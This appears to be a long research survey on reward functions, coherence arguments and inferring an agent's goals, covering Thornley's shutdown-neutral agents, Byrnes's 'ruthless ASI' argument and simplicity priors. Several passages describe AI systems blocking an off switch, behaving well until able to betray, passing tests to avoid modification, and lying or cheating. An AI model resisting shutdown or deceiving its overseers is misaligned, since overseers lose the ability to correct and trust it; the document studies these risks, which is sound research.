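In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate look at more familiar kinds of goal, including those that combine several objectives. Suppose a robot has one meal to give away on each of two days, and its goal is to maximize the number of meals received by whichever of Ann and Bob gets fewer. It should feed Ann and then Bob, or Bob and then Ann. For the same reason as in the junction example, no Markov reward makes only these two plans optimal.

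Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if some fixed weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. Apart from degenerate cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express the goal of giving one objective absolute priority over another, or of maximizing one while keeping another above a threshold. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with thresholds for expected totals can violate independence, in which case no utility function over histories, additive or not, fits them.

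Caution about risk causes a similar problem. Suppose a designer wants an agent to maximize the expected logarithm of its total reward, so that it avoids large gambles. The designer might look for a new Markov reward whose total is the logarithm of the old total. Skalse and Abate prove that no such reward exists if γ is at least 0.5 and the old reward isn't trivial. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories the same way, their totals can differ only in scale and zero point.

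*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives an example that shows why cautious agents may need to remember the past. An agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 more. Its score is its average total minus three times the variance of that total. If it always takes 1, its average total is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so its score is 0.75. If it takes the opposite of what it received first, its total is always 1, so its score is 1. The best choice therefore depends on the first payment, but a Markov reward for the second step can't depend on that payment unless the current state records it.

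Other goals concern what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. In a known environment, we can penalize every state from which the agent can't return. But the agent may be able to return from a state in one environment and not in another, so Skalse and Abate conclude that no single reward expresses this goal in all environments.

People's ability to switch off an AI system is similar. Another commenter on Byrnes's post argued that this ability depends on what would happen if people tried to use it, not only on what does happen. If nobody ever presses the switch, the history may not show whether it would have worked. Byrnes suggested scoring complete histories, including what happens inside the system, by how well the system respects human control.

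### Giving the reward a memory

One solution is to make the reward depend on selected facts about the past. A reward machine does this with a small set of internal states that change as the agent makes progress. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) describes an office robot that has to complete three sub-tasks in order and receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for them. The machine's state records which sub-task comes next.

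At the junctions, the robot only needs to remember its first turn. We can then give it a reward of 1 for turning the other way at the second junction, which makes "left, right" and "right, left" the only optimal routes. But the second junction now counts as two states, depending on the robot's first turn.

The more of the past the state records, the more behaviour the restriction allows. If the state records the whole history, the reward r(t; h) depends only on the current state and the latest step, so it is Markov. The restriction then excludes nothing, just as a preference over final states excludes nothing if those states include a perfect logbook. Skalse and Abate mention a related exception to their result about risk. If the environment is a tree, in which different paths never meet, a Markov reward can transform the totals in any way. A language model's text forms such a tree.

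*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to specify goals by which rankings of policies they can produce. None of them can express everything the others can and is also straightforward to optimize with current techniques. For example, reward machines can express some tasks that formulas about what happens "always" or "eventually" can't, and vice versa.

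Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and that we should interpret rewards through the preferences they express. They mention work from 2025 in which an agent tracks a running total, which allows goals such as keeping that total within a range.

### Preferences only between histories of the same length

Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI agents that don't resist shutdown gives them preferences only between histories of the same length. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random.

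Suppose the agent could have a short run, a long run in which it earns $10 for its user, or an equally long run in which it earns $20. When offered the short run and either long run, it chooses at random, but it always chooses the $20 run over the $10 run. No utility function fits these choices, since both long runs would need the same utility as the short one. The agent's preferences violate completeness, but they still have empirical content, because we could refute the claim that an agent has them by observing that it always chooses a longer run over a shorter one.

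An agent is usually uncertain how long it will run, so Thornley extends the condition to lotteries. The agent then has preferences only between lotteries in which exactly the same lengths are possible. Thornley shows that, given some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely each length is and behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect the probability of shutdown at any moment.

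For example, suppose the agent can pay $1 to block its off switch:

| Option | Earnings if shut down early | Earnings if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | $10 | $20 | 50% |
| Block the switch | $9 | $19 | 90% |

An agent that maximizes expected earnings blocks the switch, because blocking it raises the average from $15 to $18. Thornley's agent gives each length a weight that doesn't depend on which option it is considering. Leaving the switch alone earns $1 more at either length, so this agent leaves it alone whatever the weights are.

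Both options here leave some chance of early and late shutdown, so the agent has a preference between them. This answers the worry that an agent that chooses at random between different lengths would sometimes block the switch. But if blocking had no downside for the agent, the options would tie, and ignoring the probabilities of different lengths wouldn't be enough to stop it from blocking the switch.

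Incomplete preferences can also expose an agent to money pumps. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid them by making a plan and sticking to it, even if some philosophers consider this irrational. To train such preferences, Thornley suggests giving an agent less reward when it repeatedly chooses runs of the same length, while preventing it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. The agent then does best by choosing the length at random. Thornley and colleagues tried this on simple reinforcement-learning agents and found that it worked.

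## Arguments that an AI's preferences will concern future outcomes

A utility function over final states rules out many policies, but this applies to a particular AI system only if its preferences are about final states. Thornley's agents would be designed to have another kind of preferences. So anyone who predicts that advanced AI will gather resources or resist shutdown needs a reason to think that it will care how the world turns out.

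### The argument in two parts

In 2026 a commenter on Shah's post divided the case for expecting danger into two claims:

1. Future outcomes are what matters to the agent, for some reason that the argument has to supply.
2. If future outcomes are what matters to a very competent agent, it will tend to acquire resources, protect itself and resist interference.

"Future outcomes" here means what the world is like after the agent acts, which is only part of what an agent's preferences could rank. The second claim relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same means are useful for most goals. For example, an AI system that wants a city to have clean air in 2050 can do more to bring that about if it is still running in 2049.

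The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can't show that an AI's preferences will concern future outcomes, because it takes the set of outcomes as given. One commenter offers the counterexample of an agent that wants to avoid all planning and act at random. It never needs money or spare parts, however good it becomes at satisfying this desire.

Shah used to hear an argument that skipped this premise, and reconstructed it in a 2021 reply to AI Impacts. According to the argument, superintelligent agents will follow the principles of rationality and therefore satisfy the axioms, so we can model them as expected-utility maximizers, so they will pursue the usual instrumental goals and kill us all. The last step doesn't follow. One talk that seemed to argue this way mentioned that the AI has "objects of concern", but Shah thought listeners could easily miss that this was an assumption.

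Shah also argues that something is missing by considering a world without chance, where an AI system could predict everything. The system would presumably be no less dangerous there, but the axioms would require little more than transitivity, and it would be very strange if we could infer a catastrophe from transitivity alone.

### The 2026 exchange

Yudkowsky objected in a comment on Shah's post that this misses how the original argument works. If an AI system's preferences formed a cycle, like the pizza diner's, almost any training that grades later outcomes would penalize the resulting strategies for going in circles. Natural selection does much the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. A system could in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but Yudkowsky argues that training would eliminate that preference.

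As a practical example, he cites AI systems breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thinks systems with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to carry out the break-in.

Suppose an agent in the three-state world receives 10 points for being in A after nine steps and loses a point for every move. If it starts in A and stays there, it scores 10. If it circles through B and C three times, it also ends in A but scores only 1. Training that favours high scores will therefore eliminate the circling.

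However, an agent that likes moving to A from anywhere else, and likes staying once it is there, scores exactly as well as an agent that wants to be in A. Training removes preferences that lead to low-scoring behaviour, but some preferences about histories lead to perfect scores and so can remain.

The commenter who had divided the argument in two accepted Yudkowsky's point about training as valid support for the first claim. Developers already train systems this way, especially with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the system has completed a task. The commenter has a "very strong default expectation" that powerful AI systems will care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees it, and the commenter thinks this leaves an important opening for people who want to build safer systems. The commenter also thinks Yudkowsky's earlier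 writing tended to assume the premise without arguing for it.

Another reader replied that "coherence arguments" has always been a broad term that includes arguments like Yudkowsky's. The commenter preferred to separate the mathematics from a forecast about what AI developers will do. This division seems more useful, because we can check a proof without knowing anything about AI companies, but not the forecast.

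The commenter also imagined a class of teenagers running a pretend stock market. They don't care about ending up with money, but they love pushing prices to their favourite silly numbers, so anyone who wanted money could easily profit. The other reader answered that those teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the coherent traders to set the prices. That is a good reason to expect coherent prices, but it depends on the market's rules. If the teacher gave everyone new money each morning, the silly prices could continue.

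### Results, imitation and short objectives

People usually want AI systems to get results, and results are often easier to grade than conduct. A trading firm can see its profits every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal.

Byrnes gives a more general argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. If an AI system can found a company and run it for years, something other than chance must explain how it finds actions that work. Byrnes thinks only two explanations are realistic. Either the system has desires about the future and searches for ways to fulfil them, or it imitates competent people. Byrnes expects a system of the first kind to be ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent this. Such a system might turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

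Language models first learn to predict human text, a stage called pretraining, and Byrnes attributes most of their abilities to this imitation. *Foom & Doom 2*, an earlier post by Byrnes, illustrates the claim with guesses about how likely a model is to answer a request for a difficult proof correctly:

| Stage | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
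| After training on human or AI ratings | 1% |
| After training on verifiable rewards | 30% |

On these figures, the chance rises by 49.5 factors of ten, and pretraining accounts for about 47 of them. But we can't infer from this what the model cares about, because much of the improvement would come from just learning to write mathematical English, and the later stages could still change what the model uses its abilities for.

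Byrnes worries that training on ratings can't distinguish a decent system from one that behaves well until it has a chance to betray people, because both get good ratings. Training on verifiable rewards then favours success by any means. Byrnes expects this to make systems more ruthless, partly because some heavy users reported that newer models lied and cheated more. Such reports are weak evidence about the models' preferences, since a model could also cheat out of habit if its training happened to reward cheating.

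One reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* thought it more than 50% likely that training a good character into a language model would keep it decent even as it learned to pursue long-term goals, just as a good scientist can be ambitious and still refuse to do something dangerous. Byrnes answered that a system that keeps learning long enough without human input needs some standard for deciding which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thought this standard amounted to an objective, and that the more the system learned from it, the less would remain of the character it got from human text. The reader replied that people choose subgoals to fit their existing values, and often notice when the two diverge. Whether an AI system would do the same is an empirical question, and neither had an experiment to settle it.

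Another reason to expect preferences about outcomes is that programmers have to write down many objectives, and short ones are easier to write. "1 point if the floor is clean at the end" fits on one line, while the function that Shah's recipe builds for an arbitrary policy may need a separate entry for every history. *Foom & Doom 2* gives the example of a program that played Tetris and paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. But "1 point for every wipe" is just as short, and it is about a cleaning robot's actions. Requiring a short objective therefore rules out most of Shah's functions, but the remaining ones need not be about the future. A system also may not come to care about what its reward function measures.

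A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* thinks critics underestimate how much we know before we apply any theorem. Yudkowsky's examples usually say what people want, such as a hospital manager who cares only about how many lives he saves. Similarly, we can assume that an advanced AI is useful for some set of tasks and can overcome a wide range of obstacles. We use coherence only after these assumptions have narrowed down the AI's possible goals. This version of the argument rules out the twitching robot, but only because it assumes usefulness and generality.

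### Grace's argument that coherence exerts a pull

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued in 2021 that coherence can matter even if it doesn't logically exclude any behaviour, because it can make some behaviour more likely. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on what is going on inside it. For example, two couples might be sitting in separate parked cars, one happy to stay there and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second couple to drive off once they agree.

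In Grace's more practical example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. The assistant might simply like accepting offers. But if it wants the user to have money and a good membership, and weighs these inconsistently across offers, it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and it may lose out to more consistent competitors.

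Grace expects such changes to be small. Suppose an agent is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue ones. It is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop a desire to ride a dolphin. It would then waste less and pursue much the same things more effectively. But an agent that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays is under no such pressure to change. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, and humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

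Shah replied that the argument works if we assume that the agent cares about things and that those things are probably simple. But this assumes that the agent already has goals, and Shah questioned whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about anything. Grace then distinguished between weak and strong goals. A system has weak goals if it has some drive toward something at least some of the time, and strong goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. They agreed that coherence could push a system from weak goals to strong ones, though neither knew how hard it would push. Grace's argument therefore can't show that a system will have goals in the first place.

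Ngo's deeper objection was that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to maximize expected utility. He compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points run out. We can prove theorems about health points, and they obviously have something to do with health, but real people don't have any. Another reader answered that health points would be a great discovery if they helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed about that use, but wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by maximizing its health points.

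This objection is a serious problem for Grace's argument, which needs internal preferences that we can identify separately from behaviour. Grace acknowledged that it wasn't clear what should count as an internal preference. Still, the argument predicts that if the gym assistant wants to save money, it will change its choices, if it can, once it sees that it is paying more for less, but that it won't change them if it only likes accepting offers.

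### Preferences about conduct

Developers grade conduct as well as results. In a comment on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Byrnes says that Anthropic's training, which uses a written constitution, gives its models a preference both for being helpful, harmless and honest now and for remaining so. The second preference is about the future, so it could lead a model to resist changes to itself. The training method MONA goes further in grading conduct by rewarding an agent for the current step and for an overseer's judgement of its action, but not for what happens later.

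Some people expect preferences about the future to prevail over other preferences as an AI system becomes more capable and reflects on itself. One commenter argued that a system that objects to committing murder itself needn't build a successor with the same objection, while a system that wants more people to be alive will build a successor that wants this too. An opponent replied that a person who truly valued integrity would pass it on if told to build an honest successor, and the first commenter agreed that this was true given those instructions. Byrnes also doubts that preferences about the future must prevail, because an agent that cares about something is unlikely to plan to stop caring about it.

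The argument from competition is harder to dismiss. Byrnes points out that, other things being equal, agents that care only about the distant future will have more influence on it than agents with additional concerns. But they might achieve their goals by creating agents unlike themselves. Another commenter imagined a mind that wants only to map one branch of mathematics. Supervising researchers takes a lot of resources, so this mind might do better to create researchers who love mathematics in general and let them work unsupervised.

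Some defenders of Yudkowsky say they always meant utility functions over whole histories. They think critics who want an AI system to care about something other than the distant future should write down its utility function, because it may be so complicated that training is unlikely to produce it. Their reply answers the charge that they overlooked promises and fair procedures, but it gives up the restriction to final states, so their predictions now depend on which utility functions over histories count as simple.

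### How to tell what a trained system wants

A cleaning robot that always leaves clean floors in training might want clean floors, enjoy wiping up dirt or copy a human cleaner. To find out which, we need situations in which these explanations predict different behaviour. Suppose that wiping takes a little effort, which the robot would rather avoid if it gained nothing by it:

| What the robot wants | A sprinkler will soon wash the dirty floor | The floor is clean, but there is coffee to spill | Only an unfamiliar machine can remove the dirt |
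|---|---|---|---|
| A clean floor at the end | Waits | Leaves the coffee alone | Tries to work the machine |
| To wipe up as much dirt as possible | Wipes before the sprinkler starts | Spills the coffee and wipes it up | Keeps wiping |
| To do what a human cleaner would do | Waits if the cleaner would | Leaves the coffee alone | Has no example to follow |

If a cleaning robot changes its method whenever the old one stops producing clean floors, and stops working when the floor will become clean anyway, that is good evidence that its preferences concern the outcome. We have to write down these predictions before observing the robot, because some utility function over histories will fit whatever it does.

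To see whether the robot also cares about conduct, we could offer it a quicker way to get a clean floor that breaks a rule, when it has good reason to believe nobody will find out. If it follows the rule even though that takes longer, it probably doesn't care only about clean floors. We could also ask it to train a replacement and see whether it passes the rule on. But a system that cares about the future has a reason to pass such tests if it suspects that its developers would otherwise change it. Breaking the rule is therefore stronger evidence about what the system wants than following it.

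## Simplicity priors on utility functions

Byrnes answered the logbook objection by pointing out how complicated some utility functions would be, and Yudkowsky's defenders made the same argument once they allowed utility functions over whole histories. To make predictions from this idea, we need a way to measure how complicated a utility function is.

Simplicity is usually measured by description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs the object. Picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂N bits, so picking one of four directions takes 2 bits and one of 1,024 policies takes 10. A thousand identical twitches take far fewer bits to describe than a thousand random moves, because a short loop can print them.

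A simplicity prior turns description lengths into probabilities by giving a utility function of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, suggested a prior of this kind for working out what a physical object "wants". By Bayes' theorem,

P(u | object) is proportional to P(object | u) · P(u).

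The first factor is the probability that somebody who wanted to maximize u would choose this object. It penalizes goals that almost anything would serve, such as increasing entropy, because so many other objects would have done just as well. The second factor is the simplicity prior, which penalizes utility functions tailored to the object.

Both penalties apply to the cleaning robot. Suppose its policy has no pattern, so we need 10 bits to pick it out of the 1,024 possible policies. The trivial utility function, which rewards exactly the actions the policy takes, also needs 10 bits, one for each situation. A utility function that gives 0 to everything needs almost none, but it makes all 1,024 policies optimal, so we need another 10 bits to record which one the robot follows. Neither function lets us describe the policy in fewer than 10 bits. A utility function explains behaviour in this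 sense only if specifying the function and the choices it leaves open takes fewer bits than specifying the policy directly.

### A path across a grid

A robot starts in the bottom-left cell of a 10-by-10 grid and reaches the top-right cell in 18 moves, the fewest possible. Each move is up, down, left or right, so a list of the moves takes 18 × 2 = 36 bits.

We could instead describe the robot as taking a shortest path to the top-right cell. Picking that cell out of 100 takes about 6.6 bits. Every shortest path consists of nine moves up and nine moves right in some order, which gives

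18!/(9! · 9!) = 48,620

paths, and picking the robot's path takes another 15.6 bits. The total is 22.2 bits plus the length of the planner, the program that works out shortest paths to a given goal. This description is shorter than the list if the planner takes less than about 13.8 bits.

That is less than two characters of ordinary computer text, so the planner won't fit unless the programming language already has one built in. But we need to describe the goal and the planner only once, however much behaviour they explain. Suppose we know the robot's move in each of the other 99 cells. A table of these moves takes 198 bits. If every move brings the robot closer to the top-right cell, we need 6.6 bits for the goal and 1 bit for each of the 81 cells where up and right are equally good. The remaining 18 cells need no extra bits because only one move helps. The total is 87.6 bits, which leaves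 110 bits for the planner.

Some descriptions that don't mention a goal are shorter than a list, though. If the robot's path alternates between up and right, we can describe it with the rule "alternate up and right". The two directions take 4 bits, and the instruction to repeat them should take only a few more. This is probably shorter than both the list and the goal. Even if the path has no pattern, as long as the robot only moves up and right, we need just 2.6 bits to pick those two directions out of four and 18 bits to list the moves. The total of 20.6 bits is less than the 22.2 we needed for the goal before adding the planner. A single path across an open grid is therefore poor evidence that the robot has a goal.

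An obstacle would help distinguish these descriptions. If we put a wall across the alternating path, a robot that just alternates will bump into it, while one trying to reach the corner will go around. If the only way around includes a move to the left, the robot that never moves left will get stuck too. The goal-based description stays the same for every arrangement of walls, but the other descriptions need an exception for each wall the robot avoids.

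### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this kind of comparison into a calculation. It calls a system a device when we describe it by how it responds to its inputs, and an agent when we describe it by what it optimizes. The distinction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who regarded the thermostat as a borderline case. The rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as short as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting". By contrast, a neural network that plays Go is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the goal of winning at Go is easy to state.

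Orseau and colleagues give "agent" and "device" a probability of one half each, calculate how probable the observed moves are under each, and apply Bayes' theorem. In the general theory, each device and each goal can have a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. Their experiments use a simpler setup, in which a system moves around a walled grid containing a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon, and the four possible goals, one for each balloon, are equally likely. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it. These have 24 possible combinations, so there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) deterministic devices. The calculation also includes devices that choose at random.

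The agents sometimes make mistakes. An agent takes one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and one of the other moves with probability ε, and every value of ε from 0 to 1 is equally likely in advance. For example, suppose a system faces ten positions with a single best move each, and finds it nine times. If we average over ε, these ten moves have a probability of

1/3 × 1/110 = 1/330.

The 1/3 is there because the system could have made any of three wrong moves, and the 1/110 is the average of (1 − ε)⁹ε. Their product corresponds to 8.4 bits, or 10.4 with the 2 bits for picking a balloon. A list of the moves takes 20 bits, so the goal is a shorter description even with the mistake.

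Here are some of the results, converted to bits:

| What the system did | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | almost 0 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 | 99.9% |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 | almost 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 93 | 44 | almost 1 |
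| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 | 8% |

For the system that switched balloons, Orseau and colleagues used a version that lets agents occasionally change their goal. Without goal changes, describing the system as an agent takes 133 bits, and "device" is more probable. The last row shows a limitation of having only two categories. A plain list of 100 random moves takes 200 bits, so neither description is useful, but the method still gives "device" a probability of 92%.

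The comparison also depends on the abilities given to agents and devices. The agents have a map and can find the shortest routes with no penalty for computation, while the devices see one cell ahead. If a device could be any program, one device would be the program that finds the shortest route to the magenta balloon. Describing a system as an agent could then never save more than a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a general planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing devices for their running time. But everything might then look like an agent, because agents' planning would still not be penalized. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues propose counting the length of the utility function twice. They describe the resulting probability as subjective, which seems right given how much it depends on such choices.

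*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* applies the same idea to the twitching robot. A program that repeatedly prints "twitch" is shorter than one that models the whole world and picks the action with the best consequences, so it is simpler to describe the robot as a mechanism. Shah agreed that this captures part of what we mean by a goal, but thought that, as an argument about danger, it would also apply to harmless machines. Many people's best model of their laptop is that it is trying to do something, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world.

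### Kosoy's definition

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a stricter condition. The goal must be much simpler than both the policy and any other policy that achieves it equally well.

Let U be a utility function and ζ a prior, meaning the agent's initial beliefs about how its environment works. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if we can find some U and ζ such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

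C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀||ζ) + C(U) + g.

C measures complexity in bits, and ζ₀ is a standard simplicity prior over environments. D(ζ₀||ζ) is the relative entropy, which is never negative and measures how far ζ departs from ζ₀. Kosoy included this term because contrived beliefs can explain any behaviour as easily as a contrived goal can. For example, we could explain a robot's twitching by saying it believes that doing anything else would be disastrous.

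The condition applies to π itself, since π does at least as well as π. Substituting π for π′ and rearranging gives

g ≤ C(π) − C(U) − D(ζ₀||ζ).

Let U be the trivial utility function for π. We can recover π from U by always picking the action that U rewards, so C(π) is at most a few bits larger than C(U), and g is at most a few bits. One reader objected that the trivial function adds hardly any overhead to the policy, so every policy would seem to qualify. Kosoy answered that a policy qualifies only if the overhead is substantially negative, meaning that the goal is much shorter than the policy.

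The twitching robot scores low for another reason, the simplicity of its policy. If the policy takes 10 bits to describe, g can't exceed 10, whatever the utility function and prior, because the two terms we subtract from those 10 bits can't be negative.

Suppose instead that a robot follows a list of 1,000 random left and right turns, which takes about 1,000 bits, and that U is 0 everywhere. The score is close to zero, even though the inequality for g would allow almost 1,000. This is because the definition covers every policy that does as well as π, and "always turn left" does just as well under U and takes only a few bits.

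A strong chess player can score high because a short program can check for checkmate, while a program that plays well in a reasonable time probably has to be much longer. This works only if C takes computing time into account, since "examine every possible continuation and pick the best move" is also a short program. Kosoy's first version therefore adds terms for the logarithm of time and memory to the length of the program. Searching through all strings of n bits then adds about as much to C as storing n bits in the program. A later version uses length alone, with a simplicity prior that no program can compute.

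The robot on the open grid gets a low score because "go up as far as possible, then right" achieves its goal and is very short. With enough data, Orseau and colleagues' method could still classify the robot as an agent. Kosoy's definition depends on how difficult a goal is to achieve and on how well it summarizes behaviour.

A high score may not identify a policy's goal, because different utility functions can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy conjectured that for sufficiently intelligent policies, optimizing any of the candidate utility functions would come close to optimizing the others. Kosoy later thought the formal statement was false, but that some other version might hold.

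### What people want and how they plan

These methods assume that an agent takes the best action, apart from random mistakes or limited computing power. But people also make systematic mistakes, and we often want to know what they would have done without those mistakes. An AI system meant to help someone quit smoking shouldn't conclude from each cigarette that they want to smoke.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether simplicity is enough to infer both a person's reward function and how that person makes decisions. They define a planner p as a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a person's policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows what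 the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

Without a simplicity prior, every reward function is compatible with every policy π, because the planner might ignore the reward and return π. Let (p*, R*) be the pair of planner and reward function that fits our ordinary judgement of what the person wants and where they go wrong. Their main theorem, which adds the prior, states informally that some degenerate pairs compatible with the same policy are simpler than (p*, R*), and that a pair with the opposite reward function, −R*, is about as simple.

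The proof uses three degenerate pairs:

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Follow π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | They want nothing |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | They want to do exactly what they do |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | They always do what they like least |

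The second pair combines Shah's recipe with a planner that looks only one step ahead.

The shortest compatible pair of any kind has some length L. Running its planner on its reward function produces π, which a short program can then turn into any of the three degenerate pairs. If this conversion never takes more than c extra bits, each degenerate pair has a length of at most L + c, so all three are among the simplest pairs.

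The trivial reward function, which explained nothing before, is now among the simplest. On the grid, it can contain the program "find a route to the top-right cell" instead of a 36-bit list of moves, and reward whatever move the program picks. It is then only slightly longer than the description in terms of the goal.

For the opposite reward function, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then

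(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Negating both the utility function and the planner adds very few bits to a description. The description of someone who wants to reach the corner and plans well is therefore nearly the same length as that of someone who wants to avoid it and plans as badly as possible. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, so no observation can change their relative probability. If their lengths differ by 5 bits, the odds stay at 32 to 1, and the programming language may determine which description is more probable.

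In one poker example, Alice has a full house and will beat Bob unless he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely given the cards, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and judge from the probabilities that Bob has the weaker hand. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and judge from his confidence that he has the stronger hand. Both explanations fit the call, although their reward functions are exact opposites in this situation.

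An AI system that acted on the wrong reward function could do a lot of harm. A policy's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, for any policy the system follows, there is a reward function compatible with the person's behaviour under which that policy has at least half of the worst possible regret.

### How much the theorem shows

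Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any pair can be. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the ordinary pair (p*, R*) is more complicated. One reason they give is that (p*, R*) has to include precise facts about each bias. For example, people will pay more for goods after thinking of an irrelevant high number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also note that people disagree about what is rational. When psychologists asked people about choices like Allais's, people defended different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

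One critic replied that the same reasoning would undermine the use of simplicity in physics. A "law" that lists everything that ever happens is only slightly longer than the shortest description of those events, yet we don't conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature. The critic also pointed out that (p*, R*) could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to produce π, which would make it simpler than the degenerate pairs, though perhaps only by a few bits.

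The critic seems right that the conjecture needs a better argument. But in physics, we can often predict events from the shortest description without caring how it divides into laws and initial conditions. An AI system meant to help someone does depend on how its description of them divides, because it should satisfy their wishes without copying their mistakes. Armstrong also replied that, whether or not the conjecture is true, the opposite reward function is about as simple as the original.

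Some obvious repairs don't work. Penalizing slow programs doesn't exclude the planner that ignores the reward, since it runs as fast as the policy does. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated excludes the three pairs in the table, but it doesn't exclude a combination that uses one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about rationality or likely rewards that we can't learn from behaviour alone. A common one is that people choose better actions more often, with random errors. This excludes the person who always does what they like least, but it leads to wrong conclusions when people repeat the same mistake. Researchers can also model particular biases, such as impatience. Since people often agree about when somebody else is irrational,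 they must share some assumptions, and an AI system could try to use these.

We might also look inside the agent. If we had Alice's decision procedure as a program and found that it estimated her chances from the cards, we would conclude that she wanted money. But we would first have to establish that the variable labelled "cards" represents the cards, which is much harder in a brain than in a labelled program.

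### The choice of programming language

Description length depends on the language. A language for programming robots might have a 5-bit command for finding shortest paths, in which case the goal gives a shorter description of the grid path than the 36-bit list. In a language without such a command, a program to find them might take hundreds of bits, which would make the list shorter.

The shortest programs for a hypothesis in any two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant, because a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other. This constant can be arbitrarily large. Enough data will outweigh it when one hypothesis predicts better than another, but no amount of data will when they make the same predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that in some contrived language the program for (p*, R*) is the single digit 0. Their theorem therefore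 assumes a "reasonable" language, in which simple steps like adding a minus sign take few bits.

The problem is worse for an agent's beliefs. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and maximizes expected reward. They show that for any computable policy π, there is a language for measuring simplicity that makes AIXI follow π unless it expects almost no reward from doing so.

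Suppose rewards average between 0 and 1, and AIXI gives a weight of 99% to a world in which departing from a policy π means earning 0 forever. As long as AIXI follows π, this world looks the same as the ordinary mixture of environments, so no evidence counts against it. The expected reward for departing from π is at most 0.01, so AIXI follows π whenever it expects π to earn more than that, even if π is a terrible policy by ordinary standards. If only a fixed number of steps matter, every policy is optimal under some prior of this kind. The claim that an agent maximizes a simple reward under a simplicity prior therefore rules out nothing until we also specify the language used to measure simplicity.

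This construction also seems to be a problem for Kosoy's definition. If ζ gives the standard prior ζ₀ a weight of 1%, then D(ζ₀||ζ) is at most log₂100, or 6.6 bits, however complicated the rule about departures is. A robot that makes 1,000 random turns because it believes any other turns would lead to a bad outcome could then score almost 1,000, since any policy that did as well would have to make the same turns. Kosoy meant the divergence term to exclude such beliefs, so the definition probably needs a larger penalty for them. The twitching robot still scores low because its policy is short.

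Researchers have not agreed on how to choose the language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring that the language have a short translator to or from some reference language, but then the reference language has to be chosen. The language could instead use the concepts in which people think. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes earlier work that represented goals as programs built from abstract states, such as "has eaten", without specifying which food or where. These programs captured much of how people infer one another's goals.

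### Inferring goals when we know how the agent plans

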